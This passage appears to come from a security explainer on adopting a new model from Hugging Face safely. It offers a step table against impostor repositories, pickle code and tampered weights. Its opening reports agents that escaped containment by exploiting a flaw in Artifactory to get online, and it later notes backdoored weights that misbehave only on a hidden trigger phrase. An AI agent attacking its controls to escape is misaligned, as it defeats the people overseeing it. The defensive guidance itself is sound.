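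A capable agent may also attack the controls. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got online through a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software. JFrog's Hugging Face mirror also runs on Artifactory. A company that uses a mirror to contain agents therefore needs to install the mirror's security updates quickly and watch for unusual connections. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often approved lists or similar rules stop an agent from loading a fake model.

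### A new model on its first day

Suppose a team wants to use OpenAI's Privacy Filter to remove personal details from customer emails. OpenAI released the model this morning, and an impostor's copy is already at the top of the trending list. The team could proceed as follows:

| Step | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Go to OpenAI's own website and follow its link to `openai/privacy-filter` | An impostor in the search results or trending list, or a name that an AI assistant invented |
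| Copy the commit hash from the history of `main` | Later changes by an intruder, or by a stranger who re-registers the name |
| Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one, using an identity from the publisher's website | Changes that an intruder made before the team arrived |
| Download only the safetensors weights and the settings files at that hash, and check them for references to other repositories | Pickle code, scripts such as `loader.py`, and code from a second repository |
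| Load the model with updated software on an isolated machine, and test it on made-up emails | Theft through a flaw in the loading library |
| Ask a colleague to find the publisher's link independently and approve the model | A mistake in the first step |
| Copy the files and their SHA-256 hashes to the mirror, and let other programs load only that copy | A colleague or agent who later requests a misspelled name, and tampering on the registry |

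If the mirror normally holds new versions for a week, the colleague also has to approve an exception. If the model needs its own Python code, someone has to read that code before the isolated test, and the team may not finish in a day.

Checking the signature is the least certain step, because few publishers sign their models. Without a signature, the team can't rule out that an intruder changed the files between OpenAI's upload and the team's download. Its tests may also miss altered weights if the model misbehaves only in response to a phrase nobody thought to try. The team could reduce that risk by using the model only on less sensitive emails for the first week or two, which would give OpenAI and other users time to notice a problem.
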